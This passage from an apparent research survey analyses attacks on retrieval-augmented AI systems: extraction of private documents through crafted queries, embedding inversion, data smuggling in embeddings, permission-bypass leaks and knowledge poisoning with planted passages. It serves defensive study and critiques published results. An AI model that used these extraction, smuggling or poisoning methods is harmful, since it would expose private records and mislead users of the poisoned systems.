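| The system retrieves three chunks per query | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| The full system prompt, containing only instructions | Reconnaissance | Exfiltration |
| The patient note d4 is in the knowledge base | Exfiltration | Reconnaissance |
| A system prompt with a private document pasted into it | Both | Exfiltration |

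The amount rule needs a threshold, and any threshold would be arbitrary. Suppose an attacker knows that the nurse's salary lies within a range $51,200 wide. Ten truthful yes-or-no answers, each halving the range, would narrow it to $50, though no single answer reveals much. The length of a disclosure is also an unreliable measure of its harm. Yang and colleagues found a travel application whose system prompt contained a key to a mapping service, a short string that would let an attacker use the service at the developer's expense.

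The object rule is easier to apply, but an analyst using it has to consider what the content is as well as where the model read it. Yang and colleagues found content from the knowledge base, including private documents, in 4.7% of the leaked system prompts. Agarwal and colleagues' attack targets instructions and retrieved documents together, and 67.9% of the second-turn attempts on the commercial models exposed both. An analyst can classify each disclosed item separately, as with attacks in several steps.

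Membership inference fits neither of Yao and colleagues' formal definitions. They define reconnaissance in terms of the system prompt and measure exfiltration by the number of private documents extracted, which here is zero. Under the object rule, membership inference counts as exfiltration because the secret concerns a document. It still needs its own measure of success, since a filter that blocks copied passages would not stop the system from truthfully answering "yes". Bulk extraction is exfiltration under either rule.

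Yao and colleagues tested their firewall on queries adapted from Agarwal and colleagues' attack, and it detected reconnaissance with an AUROC of 0.950 to 0.985. If the adapted queries still asked for supporting documents as well as instructions, some of that score reflects the detection of attempted exfiltration, not only reconnaissance.

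## How are documents extracted through a system's answers?

Yao and colleagues illustrate data exfiltration with a customer-service assistant that gives out home addresses and phone numbers instead of product information. In their formula, the attacker tries to recover as many private documents as possible:

$$\max_{Q}\ \left|\,g(Q) \cap D_{\text{private}}\right|$$

Here Q is the sequence of queries, g(Q) is the set of documents the attacker recovers, and the bars denote the number of private documents in that set.

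Their formal definition contains a slip. It describes the knowledge base as the intersection of the private documents and the task documents, meaning those the system needs for its job. An intersection contains only what belongs to both groups. If the hospital assistant's job is to answer maintenance questions, its task documents are d1, d2 and d6, and its private documents are d3, d4 and d5. No document is in both groups, so the knowledge base would be empty. The correct expression is the union:

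$$D = D_{\text{task}} \cup D_{\text{private}}$$

Counting recovered documents also requires a rule for when a document counts as recovered. Arzanipour and colleagues give two. Under the stricter one, the answer must contain part of the sensitive content word for word. Under the looser one, the attack succeeds if the answer y is similar enough to at least one retrieved document d:

$$\text{sim}(y, d) \ge \tau$$

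The threshold τ lets the rule catch close paraphrases, but the rule applies to public and private documents alike, so an assistant that recited the visiting hours from d6 would count as leaking. The rule can also miss serious leaks, because an answer containing only the nurse's home address may not look much like a long personnel file. It would work better if the operator applied it only to private documents and checked separately for individual facts.

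### A query with two parts

An extraction query must make the retriever select the right document and the generator repeat it. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built each query from two parts. The information part resembles the text the attacker wants, and the command part is an instruction to repeat what the model has been given. An attacker who wants d5, for example, could mention nurses' pay in the information part.

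The two parts interfere with each other because the system converts the whole query into one embedding. Zeng and colleagues found that a long command reduced the number of different documents retrieved, probably because it made the queries too similar. Without a command, the queries retrieved more varied documents, but the model repeated little of their text. A short, explicit request gave the best balance between varied retrieval and repetition.

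They tested the method on 200,000 medical conversations and 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Each attack used 250 queries, and the system retrieved two records per query. With random web text as the information part, 115 of the 250 queries made GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 tokens from a medical record. When the information part named particular diseases, 183 queries did so, and the attacker obtained 148 records about those diseases.

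Retrieval also made a model less likely to reveal its training data, but it moved much of the risk to the knowledge base. On its own, a small model called GPT-Neo produced 245 email addresses from its training data. With retrieved documents in its context, it produced at most four. But when the knowledge base was a collection of emails, the model revealed 20 email addresses and 65 phone numbers from that collection.

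In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) linked a model's copying of retrieved text to its ability to follow instructions. They compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask. Tuning raised the overlap between the answers and the retrieved text by an average of 66 points on a 100-point scale.

They also attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT in March 2024, and all 25 leaked text from their uploaded files within two queries. With 100 queries, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word novel from one chatbot and 3% of a 1.57-million-word Wikipedia collection from another. The 3% came to about 50,000 words and the 41% to about 32,000, so judging how much text was stolen requires knowing the size of the collection as well as the percentage.

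Telling Llama 3 8B not to repeat its context lowered the overlap only from 91.3 to 91.1. Qi, Zhang and colleagues got a larger reduction, to 71.3, by changing how the model processes word positions, so that it treated the query and the documents equally and kept the system prompt separate. Combining the two defences lowered the overlap to 67.3, which still leaves a lot of copied text.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

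These early studies used different data, models and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on four collections: medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and an encyclopaedia of Pokémon. They used three embedding models for retrieval (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large) and four generators (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). All four generators date from 2024, so newer models may copy more or less of the retrieved text.

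Five of the attacks use the same command and differ only in the information part. The sixth, IKEA, has no command and instead asks ordinary-looking questions about topics likely to be in the knowledge base. It moves away from topics that produce nothing and asks more about those that produce useful answers.

The table shows how well each attack avoids retrieving the same documents repeatedly. The score is the number of different target documents retrieved, divided by the total number of documents retrieved, including repeats. It doesn't measure how much of the knowledge base the attacker has reached, so a single query that returned five different target documents would score 100% even if the knowledge base held a million.

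| Attack | How it builds the information part | Score with no defence | Score with a similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | A language model writes random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | It strings together random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| IKEA | It asks ordinary questions about promising topics | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | It alternates between new topics and text likely to adjoin passages already extracted | 26.5% | 22.4% |
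| Random embeddings | It searches for tokens whose embedding matches that of a random piece of ordinary text | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | It searches for tokens whose embedding is far from everything extracted so far | 60.9% | 24.0% |

A similarity threshold discards retrieved documents that score below a minimum, even if they are in the top-k. It hurt DGEA and random embeddings most because their queries are only weakly related to the stored documents. On the medical collection, their similarity scores clustered around 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak. IKEA's extraction score rose, probably because the threshold also removed documents from the total, so IKEA did not necessarily find more documents. A threshold of 0.5 or higher stopped nearly every attack, but it also discarded many documents that legitimate users needed.

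Another weakness of DGEA is that the attacker needs to know which embedding model the system uses. Its score fell sharply when the attacker optimised queries for a different model, whereas a mismatch made little difference to IKEA or CopyBreak. If the hospital kept its retriever secret, those two attacks could be the greater threat despite their lower scores in the table.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues also tested three other defences. A language model that screened queries for signs of extraction blocked most queries that contained a command but did not stop IKEA. A system prompt against revealing private information also failed to stop IKEA. An instruction to summarise the documents instead of repeating them reduced leakage from all six attacks.

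IKEA avoids suspicion but extracts less exact text. On a Vietnamese medical collection, the answers it obtained had a 2% overlap in wording with the retrieved documents, compared with 99% for DGEA. This matters if the attacker wants to copy a novel, but much less if the secret is a fact, such as the nurse's salary, which the assistant can reveal in its own words.

The operator can also rewrite the knowledge base before indexing it, so the generator never receives the original wording. In a test on two of the collections, this reduced leakage more than summarising did. But rewriting the Enron emails would cost an estimated $6,097 and take more than ten days.

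### One record or the whole collection?

The formula from Yao and colleagues measures success by the number of private documents recovered. This suits a competitor trying to copy an entire collection, but not a visitor who wants only the nurse's address and so needs just one chunk.

An attacker looking for one record can usually describe it, and may already have confirmed by membership inference that it is in the knowledge base. One query may be enough, however large the knowledge base is. An attacker trying to copy an unknown collection has to work out what to ask about and will probably need hundreds of queries. Qi, Sahu and colleagues cover both aims by letting the analyst choose the target set, which can be a few records or the entire knowledge base.

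A defence that works against one aim may fail against the other. Zeng and colleagues found that having a model summarise the retrieved documents cut leakage by about half when the attacker used random text. It helped little against targeted queries, and the number of personal details extracted from the Enron emails rose. This is probably because a summary keeps whatever is relevant to the query, which in a targeted attack is the secret itself. A limit of 20 queries a day would likewise slow down someone copying the whole collection but do little to protect the nurse's address.

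### How many queries does a whole collection take?

Suppose a knowledge base has 1,000 chunks and each query returns 5 of them at random. A given chunk has a 99.5% chance of being missed by one query. After m queries, the expected share of the collection that the system has retrieved at least once is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{1000}\right)^{m}$$

Random retrieval covers about 63% of the collection after 200 queries and 90% after 460. Progress slows because more and more of the returned chunks are repeats. If the queries never returned the same chunk twice, 200 would cover the whole collection.

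Real retrieval usually produces more repeats than random retrieval, because questions about similar subjects return the same chunks, and some chunks are close to many possible questions while others are close to very few. Suppose half of the 1,000 chunks receive 90% of the retrievals. Expected coverage after 200 queries is then 51% instead of 63%, and reaching 90% coverage takes about 1,600 queries instead of 460. Most of the extra queries go towards finding the less popular half.

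In the medical experiment by Zeng and colleagues, 250 queries returned two records each, and these 500 results included only 331 different records. Random retrieval from the 200,000 records would have returned about 499 different ones.

### Planning the next question

An attacker can reduce repetition by keeping track of what the answers have already revealed. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, present an attack called RAGCrawler that does this with a knowledge graph, a map of things and the relations between them. It works in a loop:

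1. A language model reads the latest answer, extracts facts from it and adds them to the graph.
2. The program looks for promising gaps. If the graph lists a fix for most software faults but not for one of them, that missing fix is a good target. The program also favours subjects that have produced many new facts or that it has rarely tried.
3. A language model turns the chosen gap into an ordinary question. If the question is too similar to an earlier one, the program picks another gap.

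Yao, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who always sent the query expected to retrieve the most new documents would cover, on average, at least 63% as many as the best possible strategy. RAGCrawler only approximates this approach. A real attacker cannot see which documents the system retrieves, so RAGCrawler uses the growth of its graph as a substitute for the expected number of new documents, and the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

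In tests on samples of 1,000 documents from each of four collections, with ten documents retrieved per query, RAGCrawler covered an average of 66.8% of the documents after 1,000 queries. IKEA covered 46.1%, and RAGThief, an older attack that builds each query on the previous answer, covered 9.6%. Random retrieval would have covered more than 99.9%. The table shows how many queries RAGCrawler needed with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator.

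| Share of the collection covered | Random retrieval (calculated) | RAGCrawler (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 queries | 568 to 4,040 queries |
| 90% | 230 queries | 1,753 to 3,330 queries on three collections, and not reached within 5,000 on the fourth |

Coverage overstates what the attacker learns. It counts every document retrieved for a query that the system did not refuse, even if the answer revealed nothing from it. When the logistics administrator asked about the scanner, the system retrieved the finance record d3 but answered only "4 March". d3 would still count as covered.

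This difference probably explains why two studies disagree about the effect of k. On one collection, Yao, Zhang and colleagues found that raising k from 5 to 20 increased coverage from about 28% to more than 60%. When Zeng and colleagues raised k from 1 to 4, the system retrieved more documents but the model copied few extra ones. A larger k puts more private text in the context, but how much of it reaches the attacker also depends on the generator.

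Yao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the stolen text was useful by building copies of the original systems from it. The copies built from RAGCrawler's results answered between 38% and 53% of the test questions. Wide coverage did not guarantee a working copy, since IKEA covered 51% of a collection of scientific papers but a copy built from its results answered fewer than 2% of the questions.

RAGCrawler's queries are hard to block because each one looks harmless. A detector based on a language model flagged only 1.07% of them. Average coverage rose from 69% to 74% when a language model rewrote each query before retrieval, a step that might be expected to remove malicious wording. Yao, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across a user's whole query history, but they did not test this.

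### Reconstructing text from embeddings

An attacker who steals the stored embeddings may not need the system's answers, because a trained decoder can turn the embeddings back into text, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. This is called embedding inversion. The attacker can train the decoder on their own texts, paired with the embeddings that the same embedding model produces for them.

An embedding is large enough to hold a chunk's text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large represents a text as 3,072 numbers, which take up about 12,000 bytes at ordinary precision, while a 100-word chunk takes up about 600. Converting text into numbers therefore shouldn't be mistaken for encrypting it, although the difference in size doesn't prove that an embedding preserves the exact wording.

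Inversion is useful only if the attacker has the embeddings without the text. Many databases store the two together, so an attacker who copies such a database can read the chunks directly. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes but does not test a case where inversion could matter: an outsider steals the database password, but the operator has deleted the source documents or encrypted them separately.

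### Hiding data inside embeddings

Wanger mainly studies an insider who can add documents to the system and read its backups. The organisation's security software scans outgoing documents for private text, so the insider hides that text inside the embeddings of harmless documents. An accomplice later extracts the text from a copy of the backup.

The method groups the numbers in an embedding into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a flat surface. Rotating the point around the centre by one of 1,024 possible angles stores 10 bits. With d numbers in the embedding and b bits per pair, the maximum capacity is:

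$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{d}{2} \right\rfloor \cdot b \ \text{bits}$$

At 10 bits per pair, 3,072 numbers can hold 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes. To decode the message, the accomplice needs the original embeddings as well as the altered ones. This is possible if the insider chose the harmless documents and shared their embeddings in advance.

Using the full capacity would make the altered embeddings useless for retrieval. If the insider rotates K pairs, the similarity between the original and altered embeddings is roughly 1 − 2K/d, where 1 means they point in the same direction. By this formula, the insider can rotate 460 pairs, and so hide 575 bytes, while keeping the similarity at about 0.7. Wanger estimates a limit of about 290 bytes for the same threshold, which appears to be an arithmetic error, because 290 bytes would correspond to a similarity of about 0.85. The study's measurements agree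 with the formula, since hiding 512 bytes left a similarity of about 0.7.

Detection may limit the insider more than retrieval does. On a small set of real embeddings, a standard anomaly detector had an AUROC of about 0.6 for 64 hidden bytes per embedding, 0.86 to 0.92 for 256 bytes and 1.00 for 512 bytes. At 64 bytes each, a 600-byte personnel record would need ten embeddings.

A second test used far more training data, and the detector reached 0.83 to 0.92 at 64 bytes. Wanger credits the larger training set, but the embeddings were also only a quarter as long, so the same message changed each embedding more. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

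None of the seven vector databases and libraries that Wanger surveyed checks for altered embeddings by default. The proposed remedy, VectorPin, attaches a digital signature to each embedding when the system creates it, and any later change makes the signature invalid. This works only if the insider cannot alter the embedding before it is signed, but the insider in the study can write to the part of the system that adds documents. Signatures also don't prevent inversion, which only requires reading the embeddings.

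### Does the class have room for these thefts?

Neither smuggling nor inversion fits data exfiltration well, because neither relies on a client's queries. In smuggling, the insider has a collector's write access but uses it to undermine secrecy rather than correctness. The insider may even have obtained the hidden text outside the knowledge base and be using the embeddings only to carry it.

A simple solution would be to define exfiltration by what the attacker takes and to record the route separately, as answers, stored embeddings or backups. The route determines the defence. A firewall cannot protect a backup once it is stolen, for example, so the hospital would have to encrypt its backups. Under the present definition, the hospital could pass every exfiltration test and still leave its backups readable.

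## When is a disclosed document a case of unauthorised access?

Encrypting a backup protects it from thieves, but it does not stop the assistant from showing a document to a colleague who has no right to read it. Yao and colleagues call this unauthorised access. In their formula, the attacker is a legitimate client i, who may read the documents in D_i but tries to obtain those in D_j, which belong to another client:

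$$\max_{Q}\ \left|\,g(Q) \cap D_j\right|, \quad i \neq j$$

Q and g(Q) have the same meanings as in the formula for exfiltration.

The formula works only if clients never share documents. In the hospital, everyone may read the visiting hours in d6, so d6 belongs to the clinicians' set as well as the logistics administrator's. By the formula, an administrator who looked up the visiting hours would have carried out an attack. A better version counts the documents that client i may not read, which are all those in the knowledge base D outside D_i:

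$$\left|\,g(Q) \cap (D \setminus D_i)\right|$$

For the logistics administrator, these are d3, d4 and d5.

### The same question can be proper or a breach

Yao and colleagues use one question as an example of both a breach and a harmless query. In their opening illustration, a doctor asks for the hospital's 2024 revenue, and the firewall refuses because doctors may not see financial data. Later, they present the same question as a harmless query to a financial system. The examples are consistent if the second person is an accountant. The doctor's request is a breach because of the permission rule, so a filter that examines only the wording of a query cannot detect it.

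Their firewall therefore takes the client's identity into account by comparing the model's internal activity on a new query with its activity on the same client's earlier, legitimate queries. This estimates permission from past queries, which can be unreliable. For example, a doctor who has just become responsible for a budget may be entitled to ask about revenue but have no history of doing so.

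### The confused deputy problem

The hospital's assistant serves four roles from one knowledge base, so its own account must be able to read all six chunks. If it uses that access for every search, a user with narrower rights can receive documents meant for someone else. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, a name Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. The deputy is a program with special privileges. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, someone tricks the program into using its authority on their behalf, because it cannot determine which of its authorities applies.

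*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal version. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of reader and resource. The problem occurs when an agent opens a resource for a user and:

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

When the logistics administrator asks about the scanner, the pair (administrator, d3) is not in R, but (assistant, d3) is. Nobody has to trick the assistant into disclosing d3, because it never compares the two sets of rights. The remedy is to search with the user's permissions instead of the assistant's.

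### How permissions get lost

Even if the original files have correct access lists, the lists may not reach the index. Unless the indexing stage copies the access list to every chunk, or keeps a link to it, the retriever can select chunks only by their similarity to the query. Bodea and colleagues found no study on protecting the original text chunks in a vector database, as opposed to their embeddings.

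Permissions can also go out of date. Suppose the hospital stores a 200-chunk accounts file that logistics staff may read, then withdraws their access. If each chunk has its own label, the system must rewrite all 200, and logistics staff can still read any chunk it misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of storing permissions with the chunks. Keeping one permission record per document avoids the rewriting, but the system must then check that record for every query.

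Documents can also leak between customers when a provider keeps several customers' documents in one database. Liu and colleagues describe a test by Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) in which the database engine checked permissions on every row. Leakage fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If the percentage refers to queries, the difference is only two, and a true leakage rate of 0.2% would still produce no leaks in about 13% of such runs. The better argument for these checks is that the database does not return rows that fail them.

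Some researchers try to build the permission rule into the embeddings instead. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes Trans-RAG, which transforms embeddings differently for each access policy so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. This reduces the need for permission labels during the search.

### Following links past a permission check

Some systems combine vector search with a knowledge graph. The search returns a few chunks, and the system then follows links from terms in those chunks to other chunks that mention them. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but it can bypass a permission check. Suppose the hospital correctly limits the administrator's search to d1, d2 and d6. Chunk d1 and the patient note d4 both mention ultrasound, so a system that follows the link from d1 through "ultrasound" to d4 will add the patient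 note to the context.

In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) measured how often this happens. The main test used 1,000 artificial documents belonging to four organisations, called tenants, with four levels of sensitivity. The vector search checked permissions, but the graph search did not. Thornton repeated the test on 50,000 Enron emails, with departments as tenants, and on company annual reports, with industry sectors as tenants.

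The table shows the share of queries that brought at least one unauthorised item into the context. The first row covers 350 ordinary queries, and the other rows cover 200 each.

| Collection | Vector search only | With graph links | With graph links and a second check | Average unauthorised items with graph links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents | 0% | 95.4% | 0% | 16.0 of about 110 |
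| Enron emails | 0% | 69.5% | 0% | 7.1 of about 45 |
| Annual reports | 0% | 8.5% | 0% | 0.4 of about 39 |

All the leaks followed the same route as in the hospital example, from a permitted chunk to a shared name and then to a forbidden chunk. Planting documents to create more links raised the average number of unauthorised items on the artificial collection only modestly, to 20.5. Even without the names that Thornton had deliberately shared between tenants, 93% of queries still leaked, because the software also created links from things like dates and sums of money.

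The second check compares each item's tenant and sensitivity labels with the user's rights. It added less than a millisecond per query. The program follows all the links first and then removes whatever fails the check, although Thornton calls it "per-hop authorization". It also removes every shared name, because names have no tenant label. On the artificial collection, this cut the context from about 110 items to 56.

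The check removes items using the same labels that Thornton uses to count leaks, so it should produce the zeros in the fourth column whenever the labels are correct. The leak rate without the check is more informative.

Those figures use a strict permission rule that counts any chunk from another tenant as unauthorised, even if it is labelled "public", as 92% of the Enron emails were. Many of the leaked emails may therefore have been routine. The count could also miss some leaks. It excludes the shared names themselves, but the system gives the generator up to three relations for each name, and some of those could come from another tenant's documents.

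### Filtering before, filtering after or asking the model

An operator can apply a permission rule before the search, after it, or in the model's instructions. The table shows what happens in the hospital when the logistics administrator asks about the scanner, with k = 3.

| Method | The search returns | The generator receives | What keeps d3 from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before retrieval | d1, d2, d6 | d1, d2, d6 | The search never considers d3 |
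| Filter after retrieval | d1, d2, d3 | d1, d2 | The filter removes d3 |
| Ask the model to withhold | d1, d2, d3 | d1, d2, d3 | The model obeys its instructions |

Filtering after retrieval is the easiest method to add to an existing system, but it leaves less room for error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes it as insufficient on its own for regulated data, because the database has already released the forbidden chunk and only the filter keeps it from the model. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Namboothiri (2026) in which this method exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts what the search fetched, since a working filter would remove those chunks before they reached the model.

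Late filtering can also leave the user with too few results. If a clinician asked the same question about the scanner, the search would return d1, d2 and d3, and the filter would remove all of them. Filtering first would have returned d4 and d6. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that this shortage is likely when few documents pass the filter and permission is unrelated to similarity. For example, if a user may read 1% of a large collection and the search returns ten chunks, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that the filter will remove all ten. The system would have to fetch about 1,000 chunks to keep ten. The shortage is smaller when people mostly ask about documents they are allowed to read.

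Filtering first also has drawbacks. One version builds a separate index for each role, so it stores a shared document such as d6 once per role. According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a single index with late filtering is more efficient when the user is allowed to read a large part of the collection.

Asking the model to withhold a document is the weakest method because the secret is already in the context. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) note in *SD-RAG* that models given such instructions remain vulnerable to prompt injection. A separate model used as a filter also seems less effective than a fixed rule. *ARBITER* (2025) tested AI filters on queries and answers for several models. Filtering both worked better than filtering one, but a conventional static filter had the best precision (0.87 to 0.92) and recall (0.93 to 0.99).

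Filtering before retrieval, with a second check afterwards, therefore seems the best default, but it doesn't protect against every attack. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a document the user is allowed to read may contain an attacker's instructions.

### Two prototypes

Xu and colleagues place 19 studies in their category of defences for access control and confidentiality, but list only two that mainly enforce user permissions. One is Thornton's. The other is *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, in which Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that Xu and colleagues call AC-RAG.

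After searching the vector database, AC-RAG looks up each result in a separate permissions database and passes only the permitted documents to the generator. Chen, Tackman and colleagues tested it on 40 artificial patient profiles with two access levels, one that could read every profile and one that could read only three. When a user with restricted access asked about the symptoms of two patients, the system answered for one and referred the user to a colleague for the other. A user with full access received both answers.

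The study reports no leak rate. Its numerical results measure answer quality and compare the prototype with a system that has no retrieval, not with one that has no permission check. The refusals may also reveal information, since telling a user to ask a colleague about a named patient's treatment plan suggests that the hospital has a record of that patient. If the system replied differently to unknown names, an attacker could use the difference for membership inference.

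Chen and Taipalus (2026), in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, moved the filter ahead of the search. Their system holds 16,412 medical questions and answers, each with a label such as "symptoms" or "treatment", and each of four roles may read only certain labels. A language model identifies the kind of information the user wants, and the system searches only the permitted labels. A mistake by the model should therefore make the answer less useful without exposing forbidden chunks.

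On 500 test questions, the filter raised the precision of the retrieved context from 0.892 to 0.953 and the correctness of the answers from 0.490 to 0.562. These gains probably come from searching under the right topic, so they don't show that permission checks improve answers. The evidence for enforcement is again a handful of examples, such as the system refusing to give a doctor billing details. One example seems to contradict the stated policy, which lists symptoms among the extra categories for doctors. In that example, the system answers a patient's question about symptoms and marks it as allowed. Without an exact rule, we can't tell whether that answer was a breach.

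### Has research neglected internal users?

Bodea and colleagues conclude from the 72 papers they reviewed that most proposed defences for stored documents aim to keep personal data from reaching the system's users, for example by removing names. Exposure of confidential documents to unauthorised people inside the organisation has received much less attention.

They also scored each defence for relevance (how much the papers discussed it) and maturity (how thoroughly the papers tested it). Access control scored 0.65 for relevance and 0.17 for maturity, while anonymising stored documents scored 0.77 and 0.23. The relevance scores are relative, so a zero would mean that the papers discussed a defence least, not that they never discussed it.

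The maturity score, which is easier to interpret, averages the shares of papers that published code, used more than one dataset and discussed the costs of deployment. Eight papers covered access control, so a score of 0.17 means they met these three criteria 4 times out of a possible 24. The scores suggest that researchers often recommend access control but rarely test it well. This may be changing, because Bodea and colleagues ran their search in July 2025 and the later review by Liu and colleagues found 26 studies that measured whether a system blocked access to restricted documents or refused to answer from them.

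### Is it a separate class?

The formulas for exfiltration and unauthorised access differ only in which documents count as forbidden. Exfiltration uses one set of private documents for everyone, so a human resources manager who looks up the nurse's file in d5 for a legitimate reason would count as an attacker. Defining forbidden documents by each user's permissions fixes this, but it makes exfiltration a special case of unauthorised access in which all users have the same permissions.

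Both classes are still worth keeping. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as content that the system may use to support an answer but must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. For example, a publisher might let a chatbot answer questions about a novel without wanting it to reproduce the book. A permission filter cannot enforce that rule, because the chatbot needs the text to answer. Liu and colleagues similarly note that preventing unauthorised retrieval does not address what happens when the user is authorised.

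The boundary would be clearer if unauthorised access meant that the document should never have entered the user's context, and exfiltration meant that the answer reveals too much of a document allowed in that context. The visitor who obtains the nurse's address would then have committed only unauthorised access, and the hospital would know to fix its permission checks.

Under this boundary, the permission failure occurs before the model writes anything. Thornton's measure also counts a leak at this point, but Yao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the adversary obtains the data. The two criteria would therefore give different results for the original scanner question, where d3 entered the context but the answer was only "4 March". The gap between leaks into the context and leaks into the answer can be large. When Thornton tested three models, leaked names and other details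 contaminated the answers at a rate of at most 0.32. Measuring the context is still useful, because a follow-up question in the same conversation could reveal what the first answer left out.

### Does an accidental disclosure count as an attack?

Yao and colleagues describe the adversary as someone who "maliciously requests" another client's documents, but their formula does not include intent. The logistics administrator wanted only a repair date, and 334 of Thornton's 350 ordinary queries also brought unauthorised items into the context. Calling these queries attacks would label people who had done nothing wrong as attackers, but excluding them would hide most of the problem.

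It makes more sense to record the disclosure and the intent separately. The hospital has to fix the same missing check in either case, but it should treat a curious doctor differently from an administrator who asked about a scanner. The two cases should also be measured differently, because an attack success rate requires an attacker with a goal. For accidents, an operator could report the share of ordinary queries that expose forbidden content.

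However, the user's intent may not determine whether a disclosure counts as unauthorised access. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) studies Copilot for Microsoft 365, a commercial workplace assistant, and considers an attacker who corrupts the answers that other employees receive. One possible result is an answer containing confidential information that the employee has no permission to see. An attack has then taken place even though the employee who asked is innocent.

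## How does planting false documents change the answers?

Knowledge poisoning is the collector's attack on the facts in an answer, and it requires only the ability to add documents.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the version of this attack on which much later research builds. The attacker chooses M target questions and a wrong answer aᵢ for each question qᵢ. They then add a set of passages Γ to the knowledge base D, to maximise the share of target questions that receive the chosen answer:

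$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[f(q_i,\, p,\, r(q_i, D \cup \Gamma)) = a_i\right]$$

As before, f is the generator, p is the system prompt, and r is the retriever. The attacker cannot read the existing documents or query the generator.

### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

A poisoned passage works only if the retriever returns it for the target question and the generator then uses it to produce the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would almost certainly be retrieved, but it contains no answer. A convincing false article might contain the answer but not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved.

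Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. One part misleads the generator. GPT-4 writes about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, then answers the question from that text alone. If it doesn't give the wrong answer, it writes a new text. One to three attempts were usually enough. The other part gets the passage retrieved. The attacker puts the question itself at the front of the passage, since no other text is more similar to the question.

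The researchers tested the attack on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a knowledge base of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the attacker planted five false passages for each of 100 target questions. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The table gives the results of planting only one of the two parts.

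| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False text only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false text | 96% | 97% |

The false text sometimes works without the copied question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the false text alone succeeded every time. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can also replace the question with wording optimised to score highly, but this did not raise the success rate on Natural Questions.

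The question and the false answer in the planted text have to stay together. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work only when the system's document preprocessing leaves the planted text unchanged, as it may with short documents. If the system split a longer document between the two parts, the chunk with the question would lack the false answer, and the chunk with the false answer might never be retrieved.

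### Competing for places in the context

Suppose a supplier wants the hospital assistant to say that the ultrasound scanner was last repaired on 9 January instead of 4 March. The supplier plants a passage that begins with the logistics administrator's question and then gives the false date. In the two-number embeddings used earlier, the question is at (0.8, 0.6), so an exact copy would score 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Adding the false date moves the passage slightly, say to (0.7, 0.65), where it scores 0.95.

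The table shows how the context changes as the supplier plants more passages. The planted passages, p1, p2 and p3, have scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93.

| Passages planted | Context (k = 3) | Repair dates in the context |
|---|---|---|
| None | d1, d2, d3 | 4 March |
| One | p1, d1, d2 | 9 January, 4 March |
| Two | p1, p2, d1 | 9 January twice, 4 March once |
| Three | p1, p2, p3 | 9 January three times |

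A passage only has to score above d3's 0.62, the third-highest score, to enter the context, but the supplier needs three passages that all score above d1's 0.91 to remove the true date.

A large knowledge base gives little protection, because documents on other subjects don't compete with the planted ones for retrieval. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded for 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

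The inner product can also help the attacker, because it increases with an embedding's length as well as with how closely its direction matches the question's. If the planted passage's embedding were at (1.4, 1.3), its score would double to 1.90, although the passage would be no closer in meaning to the question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that systems using the inner product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, which ignores length.

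The 97% figure comes from conditions like those in the last row of the table, where poisoned passages fill almost the whole context. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. A passage that misleads a model on its own can therefore fail about half the time when four genuine passages accompany it. On HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time when at most five of the 50 retrieved passages were poisoned.

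The result also depends on the model that generates the answers. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks*, which introduced the RAG Security Bench test suite, reports 62% for the same attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini and attributes the difference mainly to the choice of model.

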